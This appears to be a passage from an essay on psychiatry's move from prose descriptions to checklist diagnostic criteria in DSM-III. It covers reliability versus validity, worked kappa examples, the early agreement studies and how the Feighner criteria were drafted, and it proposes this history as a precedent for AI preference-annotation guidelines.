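# Reliability versus validity in psychiatry's shift to operational diagnostic criteria, and what it implies for AI preference annotation

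## Why did psychiatrists disagree about diagnoses before 1980, and how is agreement measured?

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of mental disorders. The first two editions, published in 1952 and 1968, described each disorder in a short passage of prose. In 1980, the third edition, DSM-III, replaced the prose with checklists. A diagnosis now required a given number of symptoms from a list, lasting at least a given time, with certain other conditions ruled out. Its makers mainly wanted clinicians to agree, so that a patient who saw two psychiatrists would get the same diagnosis from both. Critics have argued ever since that psychiatry sacrificed validity for this agreement, meaning that the categories became easier to apply without becoming truer or more useful.

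In AI preference annotation, people judge which of several AI responses is better, and developers use those judgments to train or evaluate a model. Developers write guidelines for these raters, partly so that different raters will give the same answer. DSM-III gave psychiatrists diagnostic checklists for a similar reason. Whether it is a useful precedent for annotation guidelines depends on what went wrong in psychiatry before the checklists, and on how the checklists affected agreement and validity.

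### Diagnosis by resemblance

By the 1950s, American institutions were using five official classifications of mental disorders, including one for asylums, one for the Army and one for prisons. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes how the American Psychiatric Association set out to replace them with one. The association sent a draft to 520 American and Canadian psychiatrists, received 241 replies, and published the first DSM, a manual meant for gathering statistics on how common mental disorders were. Whether two clinicians would give the same patient the same diagnosis was a minor concern. DSM-II was similar, and it listed 182 diagnoses in 134 pages, less than a page for each.

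The DSM-II entry for "anxiety neurosis", quoted by Aftab in *You Aren’t In The DSM*, describes the condition as "anxious over-concern extending to panic and frequently associated with somatic symptoms", and adds that it may arise under any circumstances. The entry doesn't specify how much concern is too much, how many weeks it must last, or how to diagnose a patient who panics but also feels hopeless and cannot sleep, and who therefore also resembles the entry for depression. According to *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders*, clinicians compared the patient's symptoms with the manual's paragraphs and judged how close the match was, and they found this format easy to use. Two psychiatrists who pictured the same typical case would often agree, but those who had trained under different teachers might not, and the manual gave them no way to find out which of them had misread it.

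Most leading American psychiatrists of the time did not think diagnostic disagreement mattered much. The dominant school was psychodynamic psychiatry, which grew out of Freud's work and traced mental trouble to unconscious conflict and personal history. Mayes and Horwitz (2005), in *DSM-III and the Revolution in the Classification of Mental Illness*, explain that its followers had little use for categories because they believed overt symptoms disguised the underlying conflict. Sorting patients by symptoms would therefore not sort them by the conflicts behind those symptoms. Karl Menninger, one of the school's leading figures, held that all mental disorders came down to a single process, a person's failure to adapt to their surroundings. He thought this failure varied in severity along a continuum, with no natural breaks between illnesses. He wanted psychiatrists to ask what lay behind the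 symptom.

This was a coherent position with a practical basis. If every patient receives some form of psychotherapy, and the therapy follows the patient's life story, then psychiatrists can disagree about the name of the disorder without affecting treatment. *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness* notes that by the 1960s few people bothered to attend the association's sessions on diagnosis.

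### Two words and one statistic

*The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of a bathroom scale to show that a measure can be reliable without being valid. A scale that always reads ten pounds too heavy is "reliably incorrect" because it gives the same wrong number each time the same person steps on it.

The reliability of a diagnosis is the degree to which different clinicians, or the same clinician on different occasions, make the same judgment. Its validity is the degree to which it captures what it claims to capture. If two doctors both diagnose a patient with schizophrenia, they have shown only that they apply the label in the same way. To show that the label corresponds to an illness, they would need evidence other than their agreement, such as how the patient fares over the next ten years. Some authors use "validity"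 more loosely. *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974) defined it as the usefulness of a classification for its purposes, which for psychiatry were communication about clinical features, causes, course and treatment.

Measuring reliability looks simple: give two clinicians the same patients and count how often they match. The trouble is that some matches come free. If a condition is rare and both clinicians nearly always answer "no", they will agree on nearly everybody even if neither can recognise the condition at all. Jacob Cohen published a remedy in 1960, a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect from chance:

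kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the clinicians achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 1 therefore means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two clinicians each judge whether 100 patients have depression. Both say yes to 15 patients and both say no to 65, so observed agreement is 80%. They disagree on the other 20, with each clinician saying yes to 10 of them. Each clinician has therefore said yes to 25 patients. If each had instead said yes to 25% of patients at random, both would be expected to say yes to 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, of the patients and no to 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%, which makes chance agreement 62.5%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about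 0.47, meaning that observed agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

If the condition is rarer, the clinicians could still agree on 80% of patients, with both saying yes to 2, both saying no to 78, and the two splitting on 20 as before. Each now says yes to only 12 patients, so chance agreement rises to about 78.9%, and guessing at those rates would produce almost all of the observed 80%.

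| | Commoner condition | Rarer condition |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians say yes | 15 | 2 |
| Both clinicians say no | 65 | 78 |
| Only one says yes | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 62.5% | 78.9% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The drop in kappa from 0.47 to 0.05 reflects a real change, even though the clinicians disagree about exactly as many patients as before. In the first sample, when one clinician diagnosed depression, the other agreed 60% of the time (15 out of 25). In the second, the other agreed only 17% of the time (2 out of 12). A positive diagnosis in the second sample is therefore almost useless for predicting a colleague's diagnosis, and raw agreement hides this. Kappa depends on the base rate, the share of patients who have the condition, as well as on the diagnostic manual, so the same clinicians using the same manual can get different kappas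 in a specialist ward and in a family practice.

Kappa also depends on how finely the categories are divided. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page on kappa, gives two sets of ratings for 366 people on a scale of poor, fair, good and excellent. The ratings match for 44.3% of the people, compared with 36.1% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.13. Merging "poor" with "fair" raises kappa to 0.19, and also merging "good" with "excellent" raises it to 0.31, even though the original ratings haven't changed. Psychiatrists face a similar problem when they compare agreement on a broad class, such as psychosis, with agreement on a narrow subtype.

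Measured agreement also depends on what the two clinicians see. In a joint-interview design, both judge the same interview. In a test-retest design, each interviews the patient separately, and the patient may tell the second clinician something he or she kept from the first. The test-retest design is a stricter test of agreement and closer to ordinary practice, where a patient who changes doctors has to start again.

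### What the early studies found

Researchers hardly studied diagnostic reliability before the Second World War. Aboraya and colleagues found a single reliability study from that period, in which Masserman and Carmichael (1938) followed 100 patients after discharge from a mental hospital. A year later, 40% of the diagnoses needed major revision. The study is only loosely about reliability, because a revised diagnosis may reflect a change in the patient's illness over the year rather than a mistake by the doctor.

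The most often quoted figure comes from a 1949 study, published three years before DSM-I, in which Ash compared the diagnoses of three clinicians. In Aftab's summary, they agreed on a specific diagnosis only 20% of the time and on the major category of disorder only 45% of the time. Three clinicians are less likely to all agree than two, so Ash's 20% is not directly comparable with the two-person rates from later work. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses: 1. A Critique of Systematic Studies*, Beck (1962) concluded that methodological problems had left the findings of every study he examined inconclusive. He proposed a better design that varied the experience of the psychiatrists, the time between interviews and the fineness of the categories.

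In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses: 2* (1962), Beck, Ward and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists independently examine 153 patients and diagnose them from the standard nomenclature. The pairs agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54% of cases, a higher rate than comparable studies had reported. When both psychiatrists said they were certain, the rate rose to 81%. When each could also name an alternative to their preferred diagnosis, the pair had at least one diagnosis in common in 82% of cases.

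The last two results suggest that psychiatrists had some ability to tell illnesses apart. Clinicians seem to have known which patients were hard to diagnose, and when they disagreed, they had often been considering the same two diagnoses. DSM-I may have increased disagreement by allowing only one diagnosis per patient, which forced a choice in mixed cases. However, allowing two answers makes chance matches more likely, and *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses: 2* does not correct for this. Chance agreement also matters for the paper's most favorable result. When psychiatrists rated the depth of depression on a four-point scale, their ratings were within one point of each other 99% of the time, but two people choosing at random would be that close 62.5% of the time.

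Beck's group also studied why clinicians disagreed. Ward and others reported the results in a companion paper in 1962, and Aboraya and colleagues describe the procedure. An experienced psychiatrist interviewed the patient, and a second psychiatrist did the same after a few minutes' rest. The two then compared diagnoses and settled on the reason for any disagreement. They attributed 5% of the disagreements to patients telling the two interviewers different things, 32.5% to inconsistency on the clinicians' part, and 62.5% to the nomenclature, meaning the official list of diagnoses and its definitions.

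This breakdown did much to justify DSM-III, because it attributed nearly two-thirds of the disagreements to the manual. But it rests on only 40 cases, according to a later column by Aboraya, so the three percentages stand for 2, 13 and 25 disagreements. The causes were also assigned by the two psychiatrists who had just disagreed, and they surely found it more comfortable to blame an unclear definition than to admit that one of them had interviewed badly. The finding is good evidence that psychiatrists found the manual vague, but it is a weak estimate of how much disagreement a clearer manual would remove.

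Aboraya and colleagues list three other studies with similar results. Schmidt and Fonda had pairs of psychiatrists diagnose 426 state hospital patients and found agreement on the specific subtype in about half of the cases. Kreitman and his colleagues had psychiatrists see 90 outpatients about three days apart and found 63% agreement. Sandifer's group put 91 cases before ten experienced psychiatrists, and a second opinion matched the first 57% of the time. The similarity of these figures is reassuring given how different the set-ups were, although none of them corrects for agreement by chance, and each study used a different mix of patients and categories.

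Diagnosis rates also provide evidence of disagreement, even when no two doctors see the same patient. If two wards admit similar patients but one diagnoses far more schizophrenia, the difference probably lies with the staff. *Case Identification in Psychiatric Epidemiology* collects several such observations. Hoch noticed that the ratio of manic-depressive psychosis to schizophrenia among first admissions to state hospitals had reversed within five years, and attributed this to changes in personnel and policy. Pasamanick and his colleagues found that similar wards within one hospital produced significantly different proportions of each diagnosis, and that the diagnoses shifted when a ward got a new administrator. In *Psychiatric Orientation and Its Relation to Diagnosis and Treatment*, Pasamanick, Dinitz and Lefton (1959) concluded that a patient's diagnosis and treatment had more or less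 come to depend on the psychiatrist's school of thought. Twenty-one years before DSM-III, they asked for a standard nomenclature rather than the abolition of diagnosis, which some of their contemporaries wanted.

The US-UK Diagnostic Project showed that psychiatrists also disagreed across countries. Hospital statistics had long suggested that schizophrenia was much more common in New York than in London, and manic-depressive illness much rarer. As Surís and colleagues recount, the project's researchers conducted semi-structured interviews with newly admitted patients in both cities, rated videotapes and reviewed case records. They traced the discrepancies to the hospitals' diagnostic methods rather than to differences between the populations. Many of the patients whom New York psychiatrists diagnosed with schizophrenia would have received a diagnosis of manic-depressive illness in London.

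In the best-known part of the project, Kendell and his colleagues (1971) showed American and British psychiatrists the same videotaped interviews with eight patients, so differences between patients could not explain differences in diagnosis. According to Aftab, most of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia in some of these patients, while most of the British diagnosed the same patients with manic-depressive illness, a personality disorder or a neurotic illness. Eight patients are a small sample, and the psychiatrists split sharply over only some of them. But the pattern is more informative than the raw percentages of the earlier studies, because the psychiatrists disagreed by country rather than at random, with a majority in each country agreeing. Diagnosis may have been tolerably reliable within New York, and a researcher who tested only New Yorkers would have had no hint that "schizophrenia"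 meant something broader there than it did in London.

In 1974, the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss, a colleague at the same New York research institute, put the results of six earlier studies on a common scale by recalculating them as kappas for 18 diagnostic categories. Kirk and Kutchins, in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, report that the values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 with a mean of 0.52, so agreement was on average about halfway between chance and perfect. A table in Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, lists the re-analysis's kappas as 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for affective disorders, which include depression and mania.

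In the paper, Spitzer and Fleiss called reliability "only satisfactory" for mental deficiency, alcoholism and organic brain syndrome (disturbance from evident damage or disease of the brain), "no better than fair" for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for everything else. Kirk and Kutchins object to these labels more than to the numbers. Nobody had graded kappas before, so Spitzer and Fleiss could choose their own labels, and they chose only negative ones. The labels also covered overlapping ranges. In Kirk and Kutchins's reconstruction, kappas ran from about 0.1 to 0.6 for the categories labelled poor and from about 0.6 to 0.9 for the satisfactory ones, with the "fair" ones in between, so a kappa of 0.60 could have received any of the three labels. From the same table, Spitzer and Fleiss could have reported that psychiatrists agreed more often than chance would predict in every category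 of every study.

Kirk and Kutchins are right that the grades were a matter of choice, and the choice was useful to Spitzer. He was developing diagnostic criteria and structured interviews, which the article presented at the end as a possible solution, and in the same year the association put him in charge of the revision that became DSM-III. Psychiatrists later applied more lenient grades to similar numbers. In the field trials for DSM-5, the 2013 edition, kappas between 0.40 and 0.59 counted as "good". The mean of 0.52 also needs careful interpretation because it averages over six samples with different base rates. Still, a kappa of 0.41 for the affective disorders is low by any standard a patient would accept if the diagnosis decides which drug they take. The re-analysis supports the claim that specific diagnoses were unreliable, but not the stronger claim, common in later accounts, that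 diagnosis before 1980 was little better than chance.

Another study embarrassed the profession more than any of these, although it did not set out to measure agreement. In 1973 the psychologist David Rosenhan reported in *Science* that eight healthy people had gone to 12 hospitals complaining only that they heard voices. Every hospital admitted its visitor, who then stopped feigning symptoms. According to Spitzer's (1976) critique of the study, Rosenhan reported that all but one of the admissions led to a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and that those patients were discharged with schizophrenia "in remission". The report may not have been honest. Aftab describes the study as now known to be largely fraudulent, citing an investigation by the journalist Susannah Cahalan, so it is not a sound basis for conclusions about psychiatry. It still matters as public history. Taken at face value, it also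 shows that diagnoses can be reliable and wrong, since eleven of the twelve hospitals gave the same incorrect diagnosis for the same complaint.

### Why reliability became the target

Rosenhan's charge, like most attacks on psychiatry in those years, was about validity. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz called mental illness a myth. The sociologist Thomas Scheff regarded it as a leftover category for behaviour that nobody could otherwise explain. Gay activists protested at the association's conventions from 1970 to 1973 against the listing of homosexuality as a disorder. The trustees voted to remove it in December 1973, and the members upheld the decision in a referendum the following spring.

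The dispute over homosexuality shows most clearly how little the criticism had to do with agreement between raters. Mayes and Horwitz quote Kirk and Kutchins's earlier observation that psychiatrists had no difficulty identifying homosexuals. Two clinicians would have agreed on the label nearly every time. The dispute was over whether homosexuality was a disorder, which no reliability study could have settled. Yet Spitzer, who had helped broker the compromise, came away with a stronger wish for narrow definitions based on symptoms. Such definitions would at least look more objective and might keep the next such dispute out of the newspapers.

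Insurance also created pressure for more reliable diagnoses. For the first half of the century, most psychotherapy patients paid for their own treatment, and nobody else asked for a diagnosis. According to Mayes and Horwitz, many insurance plans began to cover part of the cost during the 1960s, and private insurers came to pay for about a quarter of outpatient treatment. Insurers pay to treat particular illnesses, but Menninger's continuum of failures to adapt did not distinguish any. By the mid-1970s, Aetna had cut federal employees' coverage to 20 outpatient visits and 40 hospital days a year. In 1975, a Blue Cross vice-president complained that psychiatry had "less clarity and uniformity of terminology concerning mental diagnoses" than other branches of medicine. This was in effect a complaint about reliability, and insurers could leave to others the question of whether the terms described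 real diseases.

In 1980 the Senate Finance Committee proposed that the government pay only for therapies shown to be safe and effective in controlled clinical studies. Such studies compare treated and untreated patients who have the same condition, so they don't work if each hospital defines the condition differently. A 1962 amendment to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act had already created a similar need for consistent diagnoses by tying prescription drugs to the treatment of specific diseases. Psychiatrists were prescribing more and more of these drugs as the state hospitals emptied, from 559,000 patients in 1955 to 138,000 in 1980. Many of those who left had psychoses or other severe illnesses for which psychoanalysis had little to offer.

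Psychiatrists also faced competition from psychologists and social workers, who charged less for talk therapy. In 1980 the United States had 28,000 psychiatrists, 50,000 psychologists and 300,000 social workers. Thomas Hackett, a professor of psychiatry at Harvard, wrote in 1977 that psychiatrists had nothing unique to offer apart from their medical training. If this training set them apart, it made sense to begin with a diagnosis, as other doctors did.

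Accounts differ on how much of the change these pressures explain. Gerald Klerman, a champion of DSM-III and then the highest-ranking psychiatrist in the federal government, called the manual a "victory for science". Mayes and Horwitz argue that no new knowledge lay behind it and that standard categories won because they suited researchers, drug companies, and clinicians who needed insurers to pay them. Their argument is strong for the disorders themselves, since psychiatrists knew little more about the causes in 1980 than in 1968. But it is too sweeping, because the videotape study and the 1974 re-analysis provided new knowledge about the diagnosticians. The problems these studies revealed would have concerned any researcher, even without pressure from insurers.

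In the opening paragraph of their paper, Spitzer and Fleiss also argued that reliability has to come first, and this argument applies beyond psychiatry more readily than the rest of the history. They conceded that a reliable system may be invalid, but wrote that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid." If two clinicians give one patient incompatible diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. If this happens routinely, the diagnosis cannot predict the course of the illness or guide treatment, because it depends on which clinician was on duty.

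The argument is sound if read as a claim about limits. Unreliability limits how valid a diagnosis can be, and the worse the agreement, the lower the limit. But an imperfectly reliable diagnosis can still have some validity, although "must be invalid" suggests otherwise. A diagnosis with a kappa of 0.5, for example, still carries information. Higher reliability raises the limit on validity but does not itself make a diagnosis more valid, just as a bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds too heavy is reliable but wrong.

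Kirk and Kutchins add a practical reason for working on reliability first. It was easier to understand than validity, and at the time it looked fairly easy to fix. A committee could write clearer definitions within a few years and test them by calculating a statistic of agreement between pairs of clinicians. Finding out whether schizophrenia was one illness or several might take decades, and in the 1970s there was little outside evidence to start from. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, the DSM-III task force knew its categories needed validation but saw this as a later step, which it hoped would follow once clinicians could agree.

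## How do operational diagnostic criteria work, and how were they written?

Researchers had to work out why clinicians disagreed before they could write better definitions. Two clinicians may learn different facts about the same patient, because they ask different questions or the patient gives them different answers. Researchers call this "information variance". Clinicians may also apply different rules to the same facts, which is called "criterion variance". For example, one may think that a month of hearing voices is enough for a diagnosis of schizophrenia, while the other wants to see a year of decline.

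In 1975, Spitzer, the psychologist Jean Endicott and the psychiatrist Eli Robins argued in *Clinical criteria for psychiatric diagnosis and DSM-III* that differences in diagnostic rules were the largest source of unreliable diagnosis. They proposed writing the rules into DSM-III, and expected this to make everyday diagnosis more valid as well as more reliable. Their evidence was studies in which written criteria had improved agreement, although Boberg and colleagues describe the results of pre-DSM-III studies as mixed.

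Written criteria can reduce only criterion variance. A list that includes insomnia doesn't help if the clinician never asks how the patient sleeps, so researchers standardised the questions too. Endicott and Spitzer developed the Schedule for Affective Disorders and Schizophrenia, in which the interviewer follows a set progression of questions and rates the illness separately at its worst and over the past week. *Does method matter?*, a study of structured interviews, traces them to the "mental status" examinations that Adolf Meyer introduced into American psychiatry in 1917. It describes structured interviews as the gold standard in psychiatric research today.

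*Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* suggests that agreement depends more on how clinicians gather information than on the rules they apply. Residents at a university clinic rediagnosed 146 of their own patients using the World Health Organization's written criteria, and the new diagnoses matched the old ones with a kappa of 0.77. But only three of the 30 residents took part, and each was checking his or her own earlier judgment, so the study doesn't show whether criteria help two different clinicians agree. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair*, a meta-analysis of studies of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, provides better evidence that questioning matters. It found only fair agreement between the two kinds of interview, and one likely reason is that they bring out different facts.

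### The parts of a rule

Cooper and Blashfield, in *The Myth of Hempel and the DSM-III*, illustrate how the wording changed. DSM-III might require a condition to have lasted at least three months, where the first two editions might describe it as having a "prolonged course". It also gave the number of symptoms a patient needed instead of calling a symptom "common" or "typical". A 1974 World Health Organization glossary still used the older style. Its entry for neurasthenia mentioned fatigue, irritability, headaches, insomnia and several other complaints without specifying how many a patient must have or for how long. The nearest DSM-III equivalent, dysthymic disorder, required at least three of 13 listed symptoms, with the trouble lasting at least two years.

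The rule for a major depressive episode has more parts. The version below is the later, nine-symptom one from DSM-5, as given in *Depression sum-scores don’t add up*. DSM-III worded and grouped the symptoms a little differently, but the design was the same.

The patient must have at least one of two core symptoms, which are depressed mood and a marked loss of interest or pleasure. This requirement excludes people who are only tired, sleepless and distracted. The patient must also have had at least five of the nine symptoms, counting the core ones, for at least two weeks. The clinician must rule out certain other explanations, such as a drug or a physical illness. A history of mania leads to a diagnosis of bipolar disorder instead.

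The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment. According to Surís and colleagues, the association added this requirement across the manual only in DSM-IV, in 1994. They also report that DSM-III arranged disorders in a hierarchy, so that one diagnosis could rule out another. The 1987 revision, DSM-III-R, removed the hierarchy, and epidemiological studies then found many more people with several disorders at once. The number of such people a study finds therefore depends partly on the manual's exclusion rules.

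Suppose a woman sees two clinicians in the same week. For five weeks she has felt hopeless, woken before dawn, struggled to concentrate and been too tired to work. She blames herself for letting her family down, and she has had several panic attacks. Under DSM-II, clinician A might choose "anxiety neurosis" and clinician B a depressive diagnosis, because her symptoms resemble both descriptions.

With the list, neither clinician has to decide whether panic or hopelessness is the underlying problem. Each goes through the same nine symptoms and can consider the panic attacks under a separate set of criteria. But suppose clinician B forgets to ask about guilt, and the patient doesn't bring it up.

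| Symptom | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood (core) | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of interest or pleasure (core) | No | No |
| Change in weight or appetite | No | No |
| Insomnia or sleeping too much | Yes | Yes |
| Physical agitation or slowing | No | No |
| Fatigue or loss of energy | Yes | Yes |
| Worthlessness or inappropriate guilt | Yes | Not asked |
| Poor concentration or indecision | Yes | Yes |
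| Thoughts of death or suicide | No | No |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

Clinician A diagnoses a depressive episode and clinician B does not. The list settled the old argument about anxiety and depression, but the clinicians now disagree because only one of them asked about guilt. A structured interview would probably have prevented this by having both of them ask.

Clinicians who ask the same questions and hear the same answers must still use some judgment. If the patient is tired only because she wakes before dawn, they may disagree about whether to count fatigue as a separate symptom. Kirk and Kutchins include such disagreements in criterion variance, which covers differences in how clinicians interpret information as well as in which information they consider relevant. Written criteria settle what is relevant much more firmly than how to interpret it. Because the rule has a sharp threshold, a small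 difference in interpretation can change the diagnosis of a patient who is close to it.

### The 227 ways to be depressed

The depression rule is polythetic, meaning that patients can qualify with different combinations of symptoms from the list. A rule that required every symptom would be monothetic. Samuel Guze, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St. Louis who helped write some of the first operational criteria, explained that they chose the looser form because very few psychiatric disorders have a single feature that every patient shares and nobody else has. Patients with the same disorder tend to share many features, but not always the same ones.

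How loose is the rule? Nine symptoms allow 126 combinations of exactly five, 84 of six, 36 of seven, nine of eight and one of all nine:

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

Some of these include neither core symptom. To count them, leave out the two core symptoms and choose five or more from the remaining seven. There are 21 combinations of five, seven of six and one of all seven:

21 + 7 + 1 = 29

That leaves 256 − 29 = 227 ways to qualify. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* gives the general formula and applies it to other disorders. Borderline personality disorder requires at least five of nine features, so all 256 combinations qualify. Generalised anxiety disorder requires at least three of six symptoms, which allows 42 combinations.

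Two patients with depression may have only one symptom in common. One could have depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue. Another could also have fatigue, but with loss of interest, guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of suicide. If each line of the list counts as one symptom, two patients must share at least one, because any two sets of five drawn from nine overlap.

Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried (2021), in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, nevertheless write that two patients may have no symptoms in common. This is true if we split the lines that combine several complaints. The line on sleep, for example, covers both insomnia and sleeping too much, so two patients who share only that line could have opposite problems. Splitting all such lines raises the number of ways to qualify for the diagnosis from 227 to as many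 as 10,377.

Real patients seem to spread across many of the combinations the rule allows, rather than cluster in a few. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues cite a study by Zimmerman's group in which 1,566 psychiatric outpatients had 170 of the 227 possible combinations. They also analyzed a large American treatment trial to test whether the manual's subgroups were more uniform. One of these is "melancholic" depression, marked by a loss of pleasure or by a mood that doesn't lift when something good happens. The 1,053 melancholic patients had 646 different symptom profiles, and the 1,443 others had 891, or about one profile for every 1.6 patients in both groups. The melancholic criteria include extra symptoms, which could inflate the count, but the researchers also found no significant difference when they counted only the ordinary symptoms of depression.

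Depression could still be a single illness despite this variety. People with influenza also have different mixtures of fever, cough and aches. But doctors can test for the influenza virus, and they have no comparable test for depression. The list is the clinician's only basis for grouping all 227 combinations together, so it matters a great deal how its authors chose the symptoms and the threshold of five.

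### From rheumatic fever to DSM-III

Many accounts trace DSM-III's criteria to a 1959 conference of the American Psychopathological Association, where the philosopher Carl Hempel spoke about classification. He recommended "operational definitions", which state what an investigator must observe or do to decide whether a term applies. His example was that one mineral is harder than another if it scratches it. Hempel said different psychiatrists would use diagnoses in the same way only if the diagnoses had clear criteria that anyone could check.

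The British psychiatrist Erwin Stengel, who commented on Hempel's talk, was reviewing the world's psychiatric classifications for the World Health Organization. In the resulting report, *Classification of mental disorders* (1959), he complained that psychiatrists could rarely verify a diagnosis objectively and that they used a confusing variety of names for similar conditions. He too recommended operational definitions. More than 50 years later, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* credited him with recommending the explicit criteria that DSM-III introduced.

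Cooper and Blashfield argue that the story about Hempel is a myth. None of the people who wrote DSM-III's immediate forerunners heard the talk or cited the paper, and two of them, Spitzer and Rodrigo Muñoz, denied that Hempel had influenced them. The denials came decades later, and people forget where they picked up an idea, but the lack of citations supports the denials. The idea wasn't new to the audience either. Psychologists had discussed operational definitions since the 1930s, and Stengel had asked for an operational definition of "psychopathic personality" in 1958. Hempel also expected psychiatric classification to rely more on theory as the science advanced, whereas DSM-III tried to remove theory. Neither Hempel nor Stengel proposed requiring a certain number of symptoms from a list, which became the distinctive feature of the criteria.

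Cooper and Blashfield find that feature in rheumatology, where doctors had used such rules to diagnose rheumatic fever since the 1940s. Mandel Cohen, a Harvard psychiatrist who had earlier worked on rheumatic heart disease, used a similar rule in a 1950 study of what he called neurocirculatory asthenia, a form of anxiety. The rule required breathing trouble and symptoms from two of three further groups. Cohen plausibly borrowed the method from rheumatology, but Cooper and Blashfield infer this from his career rather than from anything he wrote. Cohen's influence on Eli Robins is much better documented. Robins trained under Cohen, published with him, and took his methods to Washington University.

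The department there was unusual in American psychiatry because it cared about diagnosis. In 1967 John Feighner, then a junior resident, proposed a review of the papers that all residents had to read. Robins, Guze and three others joined him, and they soon decided to rewrite the definitions in those papers, which they found too vague. The six met for about nine months and made every change by consensus. They published their definitions in 1972, covering 14 disorders, and these became known as the Feighner criteria. Individual researchers had written explicit rules before, but nobody had done so systematically for a range of psychiatric illnesses. The group also gave more weight to the course of an illness, and it kept a category for patients who fitted no definition. Surís and colleagues report that as many as a third of cases ended up in that category, which suggests that the group was willing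 to leave patients undiagnosed rather than stretch a definition.

Spitzer met the St. Louis group through a research programme on depression, which required several hospitals to diagnose patients the same way. As Spitzer recalled in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry* (1989), he, Endicott and Robins modified some of the Feighner criteria and added further disorders. They issued these in 1975 as the Research Diagnostic Criteria, and a journal article followed in 1978. Their main addition was to test whether clinicians agreed when they used the criteria and an interview designed to accompany them. Spitzer already thought of diagnosis as a set of rules, since he and Endicott had written a computer program in the 1960s that turned symptom ratings into DSM-II diagnoses.

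DSM-III brought this method from research into ordinary practice. Spitzer persuaded its task force to use explicit criteria throughout the manual. One member objected that the criteria should be used only for research. The objection had some merit, because researchers can exclude patients who don't fit a definition, while clinicians have to treat whoever comes in. DSM-III also covered more than 200 disorders, up from 14 in the Feighner criteria. The St. Louis group's research could not have supplied most of the new criteria, so committees had to write them.

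### How the authors chose symptoms and thresholds

The St. Louis group had a reputation for demanding data. When Spitzer and Endicott proposed new disorders for the Research Diagnostic Criteria, Robins kept asking them, "What is the evidence?" Some of the Feighner criteria could meet that standard. The group took others, with small changes, from earlier authors, and it does not seem to have tested its main thresholds.

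The criteria for alcoholism had some of the best support. They descended from a 1962 study in which Guze and his colleagues interviewed convicted criminals, using 20 criteria in five groups. A diagnosis required symptoms from at least three groups. One group included how often and how much a person drank, but the researchers found these answers hard to trust. They rechecked the 96 people they had diagnosed as alcoholic and dropped the questions after finding that this changed none of the diagnoses. This tested one rule against another, although only in a single sample of criminals. No such test supported requiring symptoms from three of the four remaining groups for a definite diagnosis. According to Muñoz, Guze wanted to reserve the diagnosis for people whose lives alcohol had destroyed, because most of the outpatients he saw with a few drinking incidents didn't go on to deteriorate.

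For hysteria, the group relied on an earlier comparison of 50 women who had the diagnosis with 50 healthy women. Thirty-nine symptoms were significantly more common in the patients, and the group included 32 of them in the criteria. But a comparison with healthy people can't show which symptoms distinguish hysteria from other disorders.

The depression criteria were based partly on a rule of thumb. Feighner relied heavily on a 1957 paper by Cassidy, Cohen and others, which required a change of mood and six of ten other symptoms. When the psychiatrist Dennis Charney later asked Cassidy how he had chosen six out of ten, Cassidy replied, "It sounded about right."

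The St. Louis group revised Cassidy's list by discussion. Muñoz recalled that Robins had constipation removed because, although many depressed people are constipated, most constipated people are not depressed. The group added guilt, partly because it appeared in all the surveys and partly because the list leaned too heavily towards physical complaints. It also widened insomnia to include sleeping too much. These changes were sensible and drew on clinical observation, but the new threshold of five of eight symptoms for a definite diagnosis was not based on any study comparing five with four or six. The later rule of five out of nine is related to this one.

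The definition of schizophrenia depended even more on one person's view of the illness. Robins saw it as a deteriorating disorder and believed its course mattered far more than the content of a patient's delusions. The criteria therefore required at least six months of symptoms without a return to the patient's earlier level of functioning. INHN's *Research Diagnostic Criteria* contains a rule of this form, with the six months as the first requirement. Again, the group had not tested six months against any other period. In their 1972 paper, they described all the criteria as tentative and said they expected new data to change them.

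The criteria for antisocial personality disorder are the most relevant to the argument over validity. The group started from 19 criteria that the sociologist Lee Robins had used in a long follow-up study. It removed heavy drinking and dependence on public money to avoid confusing the disorder with addiction or poverty. It also worried that clinicians could not judge "lack of guilt" reliably, and the final criteria left it out, though many people would consider it central to this kind of personality. Clinicians can more easily agree on whether someone ran away from home as a child, which the group added after a study found that it helped identify patients whose diagnosis held up at follow-up. The worry about judging guilt reliably affected what the diagnosis covered as well as how consistently clinicians applied it.

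DSM-III's committees often had less to work with. The historian Hannah Decker describes two difficult cases in Psychiatric Times' *Can Validity and Pragmatism Go Hand in Hand?* (2013). In one, a psychoanalyst at the Menninger Clinic proposed adding borderline personality disorder. Spitzer had announced that he would not include any disorder without clear descriptive criteria, so he asked the psychoanalyst for some, but the association's archives contain no reply.

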